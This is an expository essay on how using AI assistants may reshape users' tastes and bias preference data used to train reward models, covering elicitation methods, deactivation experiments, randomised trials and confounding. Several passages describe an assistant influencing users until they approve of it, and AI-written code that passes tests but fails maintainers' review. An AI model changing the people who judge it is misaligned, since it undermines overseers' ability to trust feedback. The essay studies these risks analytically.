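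The gain may have come from the dialogue changing people's views rather than uncovering them. Participants gave all their labels after the dialogue, so if the system suggested a feature and a participant adopted it, a model with the transcript would predict their labels better even if they had never cared about that feature before. Several participants did revise their idea of respect in response to the system's suggestions. Separating the two effects would require labels from before the dialogue as well, or from people who never had one.

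The dialogue took an average of 16 minutes in the first study, about as long as participants needed to label 59 examples. The dialogue was worth that time for predicting judgements of respect, because small models trained on 30 of each person's labels reached only 59%. In the self-driving study, however, the dialogue took 18 minutes and reached 65%, while similar models reached 79% with 30 labels, which took about seven minutes. Blair and colleagues recommend the dialogue mainly where people disagree and data are scarce.

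Neither study involved judging an assistant's answers, and doing so would raise a further problem. Suppose the email writer's usual assistant conducts the interview. Suggesting that she might value warmth would favour draft A, while asking whether her colleague will be reading on a phone between meetings would favour draft B. An interviewer built on the model under evaluation could therefore reintroduce the influence that the developer wants to remove.

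### Asking for the value behind the choice

A user can also leave the drafts aside and say what she thinks matters in the situation. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman propose a way to collect such answers. They gather values from a group of users and describe each one on a card. They then build a "moral graph", in which each entry has a context and two cards, the second being the wiser one for that context.

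For the email writer, the context might be a reply to a busy colleague. One card could describe reassuring people that they are welcome to get in touch, and the other could describe respecting their time. If participants judge the second card wiser, the graph gains a link from the first to the second. They might judge the first card wiser for a colleague who has just had bad news. The graph can therefore keep the two situations separate, whereas a developer who pooled choices between drafts would lose the distinction.

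The cards don't mention bullet points or closing offers, so familiarity with the assistant's style has less direct influence on the comparison. But somebody still has to turn the winning value into an email, and either draft could be seen as respecting a colleague's time, draft B because it takes two seconds to read and draft A because its list of dates may prevent a second exchange. People's stated priorities can also poorly predict which details they reward, as in the PRISM ratings.

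The assistant could also have influenced her judgement about wisdom. If she has learned from six months of assisted email that considerate people always offer to talk, she may rank the card about reassurance higher as a result. Asking about values makes the judgement more general, but doesn't guarantee that it is independent of the product.

### Deliberating as a group

The methods described so far question each user separately. In a deliberative poll, a method associated with the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a sample of the public and give them balanced briefing material. The participants discuss it in small moderated groups, put questions to experts and then answer the survey again. Blair and colleagues cite this work as one reason to think that reflection produces better-defined preferences.

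A developer could use the same procedure to ask how assistants should write on people's behalf. This would include people the ordinary question leaves out, especially those who receive the emails. The email writer's colleague has never rated a draft, but he has to read whichever one she sends. He might tell the group that he skips the first and last lines of every message because he assumes an assistant wrote them. She couldn't have learned this by comparing the drafts more carefully.

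Discussion may not expose a habit that all the participants share. If they have all spent a year reading email written with AI assistance, they may find plenty of reasons for liking it. Confident speakers and the choice of briefing material can also sway a group. To separate the effect of discussion from the effect of answering the same survey twice, organisers need a comparison group that answers twice without deliberating.

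Recruiting people, briefing them and moderating their discussion are too expensive to do for thousands of pairs of drafts. A discussion group is better suited to settling a general rule, such as whether an assistant should add courtesies that the user didn't ask for. Developers already use written principles to generate synthetic training data, so one rule from a group could affect many answers.

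### Judging from the end

A person can approve of each answer an AI system gives her and still regret their combined effect on her. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a conceptual paper without experiments, proposes a test that covers a person's whole history of interactions with an AI system. The paper assumes that preferences have several layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and long-term commitments to general values, and that interaction can change all of them.

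Let τ be everything that happened over the period, and let θ<sub>T</sub> be the person's preferences at the end of it. The test, which they call reflective endorsement, is

$$D(\tau;\theta_T) \le \varepsilon$$

*D* measures how dissatisfied she is when she looks back. It is high if she thinks a readily available alternative would have been better. The system passes if *D* stays within the tolerance ε.

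Suppose the email writer liked nearly every draft but finds after six months that she can no longer write a difficult message herself. If she wishes the assistant had commented on her own drafts instead, the assistant fails the test, even though its daily ratings were excellent.

But the assistant may have influenced the person judging it. Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories, would approve at the end, so his assistant passes the test. It would have failed if it had stopped influencing him halfway. A system can therefore pass either by serving users well or by changing them until they approve, and it can pass more easily if it influences them more thoroughly.

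Waiting longer doesn't solve this, because the extra time that reveals slow effects also gives the assistant longer to change the judge.

#### A limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran don't rely on endorsement alone. They add a separate limit on how far a system may shift someone's preferences from a baseline, which is how they would have developed under some other arrangement. If π is the system's way of behaving and π<sub>0</sub> is the baseline, the gap at time *t* and the limit on the total are

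$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \qquad \sum_t \Delta(t) \le B$$

where *d* measures the distance between two sets of preferences. Suppose that the assistant makes the email writer's preference for warm drafts grow by 0.15 units a month more than it otherwise would. The gap is 0.15 after one month, 0.30 after two and 0.75 after five. By then the total is 2.25, so a limit of 2 would rule this assistant out in the fifth month, however happy she was with it. Kanwal and Tran also cap the gap at any one time, to prevent sudden changes.

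This fixes the problem with Bob, but it could also rule out the chess lessons that gave a child a love of the game. Kanwal and Tran suggest choosing the baseline to suit the setting, so an educational system might have to match a human tutor's influence rather than have none. They also require that a system not increase factual errors in the beliefs that affect someone's preferences. That would count against Bob's assistant but not against closing offers, because liking them isn't a factual mistake.

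The developer would also have to estimate the baseline from other people, so the test would no longer depend only on asking the email writer.

### Reflection constructs preferences too

The product may have helped to produce the preference behind the email writer's click. All these methods also help to produce the preferences they record, whether through an interview, a briefing or a discussion, so it isn't obvious why a developer should trust the results more than the click. Kanwal and Tran accept the premise of this objection, writing that "elicitation is itself an intervention in preference formation". They also cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak.

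In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed people's judgements through the way they collected them. Participants compared short stretches of driving in a grid game, where each move subtracted a point, a coin added one and reaching the goal added 50. People can judge a stretch by the points scored during it or by regret, which is how much the moves reduced the best total the driver could still achieve.

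Suppose a car starts ten moves from the goal, and its best possible total is 40 points. On one path, it spends three moves collecting two coins but ends up 13 moves from the goal. On the other, it drives three moves straight towards the goal. The first path scores −1 and the second −3, so collecting the coins is better by points. But the best total still possible is 36 after the first path and 40 after the second, so driving straight has lower regret. With the usual logistic formula, someone judging by points would choose the coins 88% of the time, and someone judging by regret would choose them 2% of the time.

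Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that displaying either number beside the paths moved people's choices towards it, although nobody told them to use it. Teaching people to calculate one of the numbers, with ten people in each group, also moved their choices towards that number. Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a significant shift towards points, but asking which path reflected better decision-making produced no significant shift towards regret. In a version of the game with an element of chance, another wording moved people towards a standard the researchers hadn't intended. The wording results need replication because each group had only nine or ten people, but they suggest that a developer can't assume a new question will have the intended effect.

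The researchers also reply to the objection by saying that they changed how people expressed their preferences, not the underlying aims. That is plausible for the game, because the researchers had taught everyone what coins, moves and the goal were worth. But nobody has assigned point values to courtesy and brevity for the email writer. If she changes her answer after an interview, she may have expressed a stable aim more accurately or acquired a new one. The participants who revised their idea of respect seem to have at least partly acquired a new aim.

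#### Knowing that an answer will train an AI

People may also answer differently because they know what the developer will do with the answer. Treiman, Ho and Kool studied this in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the split. According to WashU's account of the research, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each of the five experiments had roughly 200–300 participants and the sums were between $1 and $6.

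Participants who believed their decisions would train an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when this cost them money. According to WashU, they continued to do so after the researchers told them their decisions were no longer training the AI. So a single period of training an AI may change how people behave afterwards, as well as the answers they give at the time.

The participants may have been honest both in their ordinary choices and in the choices they made to train an AI. Someone deciding for herself can ask what she wants, but when she trains an AI, she may ask how it ought to behave towards everyone. The email writer might send draft A herself but choose draft B for training because she doesn't want assistants to fill everybody's inbox with pleasantries. A developer who wants to predict what she will send should use her ordinary choice, but her choice as a trainer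 may be more relevant if he is deciding how the assistant should write by default. She needs to know which of the two he is asking for.

#### Replies to the objection

The developer can control the influence of a question more easily than that of six months' use, because he can record exactly what an interviewer said and vary it at random. Suppose the interviewer's suggestions favour courtesy for half the users and brevity for the other half. If about 60% of each half then choose draft A, the difference in suggestions had little effect. If 75% of the first half choose it and only 45% of the second, the suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the developer shouldn't treat those answers as views the users already held. Agreement between the halves wouldn't rule out an influence that both interviews shared, or one that came from past use.

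Influences also differ in quality. If the email writer changes her mind because she learns that draft A gives the wrong date, she has a reason she could explain to her colleague. Seeing the same greeting 4,000 times gives her no such reason to like it, and she might discount her liking for it once somebody pointed this out. A preference can be partly constructed and still change in response to facts and arguments. She might also keep it after learning how she came to have it, which a developer could check by telling her.

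This doesn't guarantee that reflection will improve a judgement. People can invent reasons, as they did when they defended answers they hadn't chosen, and an interviewer can supply bad ones. The objection therefore refutes the claim that reflection uncovers an uninfluenced preference, but not the more modest claim that someone who has learned the consequences and considered the alternatives is often a better guide than someone who has done neither.

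### The email writer's answers

Suppose the developer puts the ordinary question to the email writer and then tries each alternative. Her answers might look like this.

| How the developer asks | What she might answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| He asks which draft she prefers | Draft A | It looks to her like a good office email |
| He asks again after her colleague has replied | Draft A without the closing offer | The dates prevented confusion, but the offer led to a phone call she didn't want |
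| He has a model interview her first | Draft B | The interviewer asked about her colleague's workload, and she decided that it mattered most |
| He asks which value is wiser here | Respect for her colleague's time | She has seen neither draft, and either could serve this value |
| He has her discuss it with people who receive such emails | Draft B for close colleagues and draft A for clients | Her colleagues said they skip the courtesies, while the clients said they rely on the detail |
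| He asks her to look back over six months | She approves of how the assistant has written for her | It saved her time, and she has also come to like its style |

The developer can't average these answers because the questions differed, but he can still learn from the pattern. She keeps the list of dates after finding out what happened, which suggests she likes it partly because it works. She gives up the closing offer as soon as she learns what it caused, so her original click overstated its value. Her answer after the interview is harder to use until he has tried an interviewer who asks about something else.

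Her most useful answer may be the one she gave after her colleague replied, because it describes an email that wasn't among the options. The ordinary comparison let her choose only between a draft with both the dates and the offer and a draft with neither. If the developer has the assistant write a third draft with the dates alone, he can train on her preference for it over draft A. He still won't know whether she would have wanted the list of dates if she hadn't spent six months using the assistant for email. To find that out, he would need evidence from a break in her use, or from people whose use of the assistant was randomly assigned.

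## Measuring preferences outside the routine

Interrupting the email writer's routine is the most direct way to find out what she would prefer without it. Economists have interrupted social media use this way, by paying people to stop using a platform and then measuring how much they still valued it.

### Four weeks without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned some users to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These users spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, were less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Afterwards, they valued Facebook less and used it much less than people who hadn't taken the break.

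Value here means the smallest payment a person would accept to give the product up for a set time. Economists can ask for this figure in a way that makes an honest answer the best one for her. The person names her price, and the researchers draw an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she receives the offer and gives up the product. Otherwise she keeps the product and gets no money. Suppose four weeks with the assistant are worth $50 to the email writer. If she names $80 and the offer is $60, she misses a deal that would have left her $10 better off. If she names $30 and the offer is $40, she gives up something worth $50 for $40.

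Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate what people gain from Facebook. But the lower value people place on it after a break isn't necessarily the correct one. The value may be lower because a habit faded, because people found better things to do, or because life without Facebook became their new reference point.

Cutting down can have lasting effects too. The Hamilton Project (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song with about 2,000 American adults. The researchers paid people to reduce their social media use for three weeks, and use stayed lower after the payments ended. They estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for about a third of social media use.

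A similar break could lower the price the email writer puts on her assistant without changing which draft she prefers. To find out whether that preference changed, a researcher would have to show her pairs of drafts before and after the break.

### When everyone stops at once

If the email writer is the only one to give up her assistant, her colleagues will still send long, courteous emails, and hers will look brusque by comparison. She may want the assistant back mainly because her colleagues still have theirs.

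In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured this kind of pressure among more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much the student would need if the other participating students at the university had also been asked to deactivate for money. Finally, they asked about deactivating all participating students' accounts, including the student's own. The table gives the average answers of active users.

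| Who deactivates for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student, after others have been asked to | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| All participating students together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

60% of active TikTok users and 46% of active Instagram users would pay to have everyone leave. The averages imply that being off TikTok while everyone else is on it costs a user $79. Using it along with everyone else leaves her $24 worse off than if nobody used it, but leaving alone would cost her another $55. Her daily use is therefore a sensible choice, but weak evidence of whether she is glad the product exists. *Product market traps in social media*, a later summary by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports that the most common reason students gave for staying was fear of missing out.

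To check whether the students disliked technology companies in general or had misunderstood the last question, Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with navigation apps. Students put a large positive value on those even when everyone would lose them, which makes both explanations less likely. However, only 57% of the people who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and they may have liked the platforms less than those who refused.

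This method changes the email writer's circumstances but not her past exposure. Suppose she would need to be paid $40 to stop using the assistant alone but would pay $10 for the whole office to stop. Her choice of draft A would accurately reflect what works in an office full of such emails, but it wouldn't show that she likes what office email has become. A break she took by herself wouldn't show that either.

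Stigma can also make users understate their interest in AI. Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026), in *Demand for Conversational AI*, surveyed 1,989 Americans about five uses of AI and found the least interest in romantic companions, which they attribute partly to stigma. After they corrected for stigma, their estimate of the benefit of a free romantic companion turned positive, the reverse of the result for TikTok.

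### Breaks from AI assistants

There appear to be no published results from a comparable break from AI assistants. A call for volunteers, the University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases*, describes a study in which people go through four phases in about two weeks. They use AI normally, then face a block they can bypass, then a full block, then return to normal use. How often people bypass the first block could indicate how strongly they want the assistant. If the researchers also asked participants to choose between pairs of answers in each phase, they could see whether preferences changed with access. But two weeks may be too short to change a taste that took six months to form, and if everyone goes through the phases in the same order, any changes could come from the passage of time rather than access.

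The closest completed study increased AI use instead of removing it. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked randomly chosen French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. This is close to randomising the amount of use, which the trials of warm and flattering chatbots did not do. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, the study included 12,365 people, and those assigned to the conversations rated them more pleasant than the comparison group did, but became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, and ate more dinners alone.

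The researchers also planned to ask how many euros each person would want for giving up AI for a week. In their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), they note that this sum could rise even if well-being didn't, which would distinguish how much people value AI from how much it benefits them. But the findings they highlight concern well-being and isolation, and nobody in the trial compared pairs of answers.

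### A trial with warm and plain answers

Kirk and colleagues ran a four-week trial that varied a model's warmth. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran another that varied whether people used text or voice (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). With one addition, a trial like these could measure whether exposure changes which answers people prefer.

Suppose a developer randomly assigns adults to spend four weeks using an assistant that writes either warm or plain answers. Steering a single model, as Kirk and colleagues did, could produce both versions. At the end, everyone judges the same unlabelled pairs of answers, one warm and one plain, to requests that none of them wrote. The two answers in each pair contain the same information, and the developer randomises which appears on the left. The answers come from a different model, so that people can't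 choose one just because they recognise their own assistant's usual phrases.

If the warm group chooses the warm answer 60% of the time and the plain group chooses it 50% of the time, the 10-point difference is an estimate of the effect of exposure. This is because the developer assigned the groups at random.

For one choice per person, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

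where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the shares choosing the warm answer. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With shares of 0.6 and 0.5, the formula gives 385, and a common variant gives 388, so the developer needs about 390 people in each group. If he expects a fifth of them to drop out, he should recruit about 490. Detecting 55% against 50% would take about 1,560 in each group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

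A study needs fewer people if each judges several pairs of responses, though 20 choices by one person provide less information than single choices by 20 people. If the correlation between a person's choices is 0.2, a study with 20 pairs each would need fewer than 100 people per group. It would also need to vary the pairs, or the result might apply only to those 20 requests.

#### What the difference would mean

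The difference doesn't show which group changed. If people chose the warm answer 50% of the time before the trial, the warm assistant changed its users' preferences. If they chose it 60% of the time, the plain assistant changed its users' preferences. To find out, the developer could test everyone at the start or add a third group that uses no assistant for four weeks. Adding a third group avoids the risk that an early test makes people think about warmth before they begin.

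The result would also give values for *a* and *b* in the simple training loop described earlier, where *a* is the appeal of warm answers to someone who has seen both kinds equally often and *b* is the strength of the habit. The preference is *a* + *b* after four weeks of only warm answers and *a* − *b* after four weeks of only plain ones. A 60% share corresponds to a difference of 0.41 in Bradley–Terry scores and a 50% share to zero, so *a* and *b* are both about 0.2. With the penalty β at 0.25, a runaway loop requires *b* above 0.5, so this habit would be too weak to start one. A habit of 0.5 could produce shares of 73% and 50%, a difference that a trial could detect with fewer than 70 people in each group.

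Encouragingly, a fairly small trial could detect a habit strong enough to cause a runaway loop in this model. However, the value of β was invented, and a habit could keep growing after four weeks. Participants will also read plenty of other text during the trial, so the measured habit would be weaker than one formed by the assigned style alone.

#### Testing again after a break

To see whether the effect lasts, the developer could withdraw both assistants for four weeks and then have everyone judge new pairs. If the shares are still about 60% and 50%, the effect has lasted. If the groups now agree, it depended on recent use. With 390 people in each group making one choice each, the developer would probably fail to detect a remaining difference of 5 points, and so could mistake a half-faded effect for one that had disappeared.

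The researcher also has to know what people do during the break. If everyone switches to ChatGPT, both groups will get used to the same new style, and their preferences could converge for that reason even if their old habits would otherwise have lasted.

### Recording exposure with each judgement

A trial can't include every style and task, and developers already have large numbers of judgements from ordinary users. They could correct these statistically by recording each person's exposure, *e*, and giving it to the reward model along with the request, *x*:

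$$P(A \succ B \mid x, e) = \sigma\big(r(x,A,e) - r(x,B,e)\big)$$

After training, the developer sets *e* to the same chosen level, *e*\*, for every answer he scores. In the earlier example, newcomers split evenly between drafts A and B, and daily users chose A 73% of the time. The adjusted model gives the drafts equal scores at the newcomers' level and scores A one unit higher at the daily users' level. The developer decides at training time which of these levels to use.

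This correctly predicts what people with each level of exposure choose, but it doesn't show that exposure caused the difference. Suppose the people who became daily users would have picked draft A 60% of the time before any use. That initial preference accounts for 0.4 of the one-unit difference, so use added only 0.6. A developer who set *e* to zero to estimate what daily users would have preferred without the assistant would predict an even split instead of 60%, because the correction would also remove the preference they started with.

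The developer could run a trial with randomly assigned groups to estimate how much using the assistant changes people's preferences, then subtract only that amount from the daily users' scores. This assumes that a month in the trial affects people in much the same way as a month of ordinary use, an assumption that is least plausible for users who chose the assistant because they liked its style.

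Exposure is also hard to record. The developer can count the drafts that the email writer has read in his own product, but not those she has read in a rival product or received from colleagues. Two people with 4,000 drafts each may have read them with very different amounts of attention. If the measure is poor, the corrected scores will still include some of the effect of use.

### When users judge answers to their own requests

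Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, identify another problem with ordinary user data. The person who judges the answers usually also wrote the request, so anything about her that affects both the request and her judgment is a confounder, a common cause that can make one seem to influence the other.

In their example, medical experts ask about obscure topics, get answers full of technical terms, and like such answers more than other people do. A reward model trained without information about who is judging can learn to score technical answers to medical questions highly for everyone, even though they are good mainly for experts.

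Exposure can cause the same problem. Suppose use has no effect on taste, and everyone picks draft A for 73% of client emails and 27% of team messages. Daily users bring nine client emails for every team message, and newcomers do the reverse. Daily users will choose A in 68.4% of their comparisons and newcomers in 31.6%. A developer who recorded exposure but not the type of message would find a gap of 36.8 points and attribute it to use.

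A researcher who knows the type of email can compare daily users and newcomers on client emails alone. But this requires overlap, meaning that people at every level of exposure must have some chance of judging every kind of request and answer. If newcomers never wrote to clients, their choices would contain no direct evidence about client emails. The model would still produce a score for newcomers' client emails by extrapolating from other cases.

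#### Three reward models with and without overlap

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens as overlap shrinks. They used a public dataset in which some requests ask for help and others try to elicit harmful answers, and in which each pair of answers was judged on either helpfulness or harmlessness. They added synthetic labels for how each pair would have been judged under the other aim. This let them vary how closely the judge's aim matched the kind of request, as if users wrote requests to suit their own aims.

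They compared three designs:

- The first adds the judge's aim to the reward model's input.
- The second summarises the request and answer as a list of features without knowing the aim, and then has a separate scoring part for each aim.
- The third adds a network that tries to guess the aim from those features, and trains the features to make it fail. This discourages the model from treating the kind of request as a sign of what the judge wants.

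When aim and request always matched in training, all three models scored just under 55% on mismatched cases, where guessing would score 50%. They improved as the researchers added mismatched examples. The second design did better than the first, and the third did better still, especially when mismatched examples were scarce. Design therefore helps when the training data includes some mismatched examples, but none of the three designs could make up for a complete lack of them.

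The models in the experiment had an easier task than a developer does, because they were given each judge's aim. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users to explain their choices or using information such as their past interactions. Past interactions would include a user's exposure to the assistant. Explanations are less dependable, because people readily justify choices they didn't make.

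Features of answers can be correlated in the same way. In another test, the researchers trained models on answers whose truthfulness and obedience to instructions had a correlation of 0.6, about the level in the full dataset. The models were 67.8% accurate on new examples with the same correlation, but 59.7% accurate on examples where the correlation was negative. If the email writer only ever sees lists of dates and closing offers together, a reward model will have similar difficulty telling which of the two she likes.

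The gold standard, according to Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, is to randomly assign requests and answers across a representative group of people. A developer could do this for a small share of his comparisons, by showing daily users some requests written by newcomers and showing newcomers some written by daily users. This would let him compare exposed and unexposed people on the same material, though it wouldn't randomise who had been exposed.

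### No level of exposure is neutral

Suppose the developer overcomes all these difficulties and knows how every person's choice would vary with exposure. He still has to choose *e*\*.

Someone who has never used the product can't have been influenced by it, but she also lacks relevant experience, which is why MacIntyre thought newcomers poor judges of a practice. For example, she hasn't seen a list of dates prevent a week of confused messages, or a closing offer lead to a phone call she didn't want. Delayed ratings suggest that learning of such outcomes can change a judgement. Other practices have also shaped her taste.

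People with no exposure are also becoming fewer and less typical. If most office workers use assistants, those who don't may avoid them because they dislike how assistants write. A score at zero exposure would then depend on the tastes of a small, unusual group, or on extrapolation from people with some experience.

Setting *e*\* to the level of current users avoids this. They have the relevant experience and will read the answers. The drawback, as in the training loop, is that users come to approve of whichever style they have got used to.

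A third option is to ask people who have equal experience of both styles. The developer could give each person four weeks with the warm assistant and four with the plain one, in random order, before asking which they prefer. In the worked example, these people would choose the warm answer about 55% of the time, which is the value *a*. This is probably the best standard for comparing two styles, because the judges know both and are equally used to each.

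When people use two assistants for equal time before saying which they prefer, the developer still has to choose the alternatives and the length of the trial, and those choices shape people's judgments. The comparison leaves out the experience of writing one's own emails, and a month of that might change which draft people prefer. Four weeks with each assistant also favours a style that people like at once over one that takes three months to appreciate.

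Choosing a level of exposure is therefore a value judgement about whose experience should count, though the developer can have good reasons for his choice. If he is designing a first session, newcomers' reactions matter most. If he wants to know whether using his product makes people approve of it, people with equal experience of the alternatives are more useful. He can also score the drafts at several levels of exposure, and if draft A wins at all of them, he doesn't need to choose one. If newcomers reject the closing offer and daily users like it, he has to decide whether six months of use taught the daily users something or only accustomed them to the offer. Counting the unwanted phone calls would help, but he would still have to weigh those calls against the benefit of colleagues feeling welcome to ring.

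## Where the concern does not apply

A developer has to choose a level of exposure only if exposure has changed the judgement they are using and they have nothing better to go by. There are three exemptions, each narrower than it looks: the judgement doesn't come from anyone's routine, the developer can check it against facts, or use has shaped a preference that the developer should respect anyway.

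Using an AI assistant doesn't change every judgement users make. In the month-long trial of warm and cold models, users continued to find the two about equally helpful, and people who discussed only non-personal topics with ChatGPT did not become keener to confide in a chatbot.

### Judgements from outside a routine

The email writer judges a draft by whether she would send it. A hired rater works from guidelines, which might tell him to mark down any sentence the recipient doesn't need. He may use an assistant at home and enjoy its closing offers, but if he follows the rule, he will still penalise draft A for its offer to talk. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls such verdicts "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements. The rater reports how well an answer meets a standard, such as following instructions, not how much he would like to receive it.

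This protection covers only the comparisons that the guidelines settle. Suppose they settle 80%, and on the rest raters follow their own taste and choose the assistant's usual style 73% of the time, where newcomers would split evenly. Habit then moves the overall result by 0.2 × 23, or 4.6 percentage points. The effect on training can be larger, because the reward model is trained on the text of every pair. It can learn, for example, that raters prefer closing offers whenever the guidelines don't mention them, and training will then favour closing offers in all of those cases. The people who write guidelines at AI companies are probably heavy users too, so they may not notice that closing offers need a rule.

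The concern does not apply to first-time users, but they lack experience and are becoming unusual. A developer may learn more from experienced users doing tasks they have not done with an assistant before. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu et al., 2026), a study led from Google, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. One of them, Liam, was mending a door and didn't know what a part was called, so he sent a photograph to ChatGPT, which identified it. He uses a chatbot every day, but he presumably had no routine of mending doors with one, and the repair gave him a way to judge the answer. His other conversations could still have shaped his taste in layout, so only his judgement of the content is exempt.

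Models that give feedback based on written principles do not form habits from using an assistant. However, they learned what the principles mean from text that people wrote, some of them with an assistant's help, and often from earlier preference data as well. Their feedback therefore leaves out habits that users have formed recently, but it can preserve older ones.

It may also be harder to challenge. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and used preferences as a stand-in. They warn that replacing human annotators with synthetic data and model judges could close off other ways for people to contest a model's values. The colleague who skips the courtesies in every email could tell a panel of people about that habit, but it would affect a model judge's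 decisions only if someone had written it into the principles.

### Judgements that a developer can check

A developer can run a program against tests, put a formal proof through a proof checker, or look up a date. The results don't depend on how long the user has had an assistant, so the concern doesn't apply to what these checks cover, as long as the developer uses them instead of people's opinions.

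#### Programmers who thought they were faster

Opinions and checks can point in opposite directions, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found. They work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 programmers who had spent an average of five years on the open-source projects they were working on. The programmers listed real tasks, averaging two hours each, and for nearly all of the 246 tasks in the study a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The effect of AI was

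$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

so a negative number means that AI saved time. The programmers predicted −24% beforehand and estimated −20% afterwards. The measured effect was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and the programmers believed it had taken about 80. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings than the programmers did.

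The programmers could generally tell a long job from a short one. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They reported those times themselves, although the researchers had screen recordings to check them against. People can apparently report how long a job took much better than they can estimate how long it would have taken another way. A user who gives an assistant a thumbs-up for saving her time is making the second, harder kind of judgment.

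The programmers were already too optimistic before they began, so the trial shows only that experience didn't correct their mistake, not that using AI caused it.

After the study, 69% of the programmers kept using Cursor, even though it had not made them faster. They may have had a good reason. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and Becker and colleagues consider it possible that they were trading speed for ease. Their continued use was therefore not evidence of a faster tool, but the measured times don't show whether they were right to like it.

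#### Why the trial is hard to repeat

The slowdown result is now old, and METR (2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025 and included 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More programmers than before declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and the pay had also dropped from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those surveyed, 30–50% said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to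 taking an Uber.

A randomised check needs people who are willing to go without the product. As people come to use it routinely, fewer are willing, and those who remain are probably the ones who rely on it least. The check therefore becomes less reliable as the developer has more reason to want it. The developer can pay people more, run shorter trials or give everyone a fixed task, all of which METR is considering.

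Meanwhile, METR (2026) went back to asking people, surveying 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could look at public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

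Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output at Anthropic. He starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. His estimate, which some of his colleagues disagree with, assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be.

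AI probably speeds up many programmers now, so the 2025 result is weak evidence about current tools. Its evidence that self-reports can be unreliable may stay relevant for longer, but it comes from a single study of 16 people. METR knows of no other study that measured the same programmers' productivity both by asking them and by experiment.

#### What a test leaves out

Automated tests also miss some problems. In another study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, to review 296 code changes by AI models from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers weren't told which changes came from AI. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strictly they judged human-written code. Some of these changes didn't fix the problem or broke something else, and others were badly written. The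 models got one attempt and no feedback, so they might have done better in ordinary use.

Tests can also be too strict. According to OpenAI, programmers often write a test to check one specific change, so a correct solution can fail it.

Whether code is good therefore depends partly on whether it passes the tests and partly on what maintainers consider good code. METR points out that maintainers' standards may change as AI agents write and review more code. A maintainer who has approved thousands of AI-written changes is in much the same position as the email writer with her 4,000 drafts.

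Even a sound test does little good if the developer adds it to users' ratings with a small weight. Suppose program X passes and comes with a curt explanation that users rate 0.3 out of 1, while program Y fails and comes with a friendly explanation that they rate 0.9. If the test has weight *w* and the rating has weight 1 − *w*, the rewards are

$$R_X = w + 0.3(1-w) \qquad R_Y = 0.9(1-w)$$

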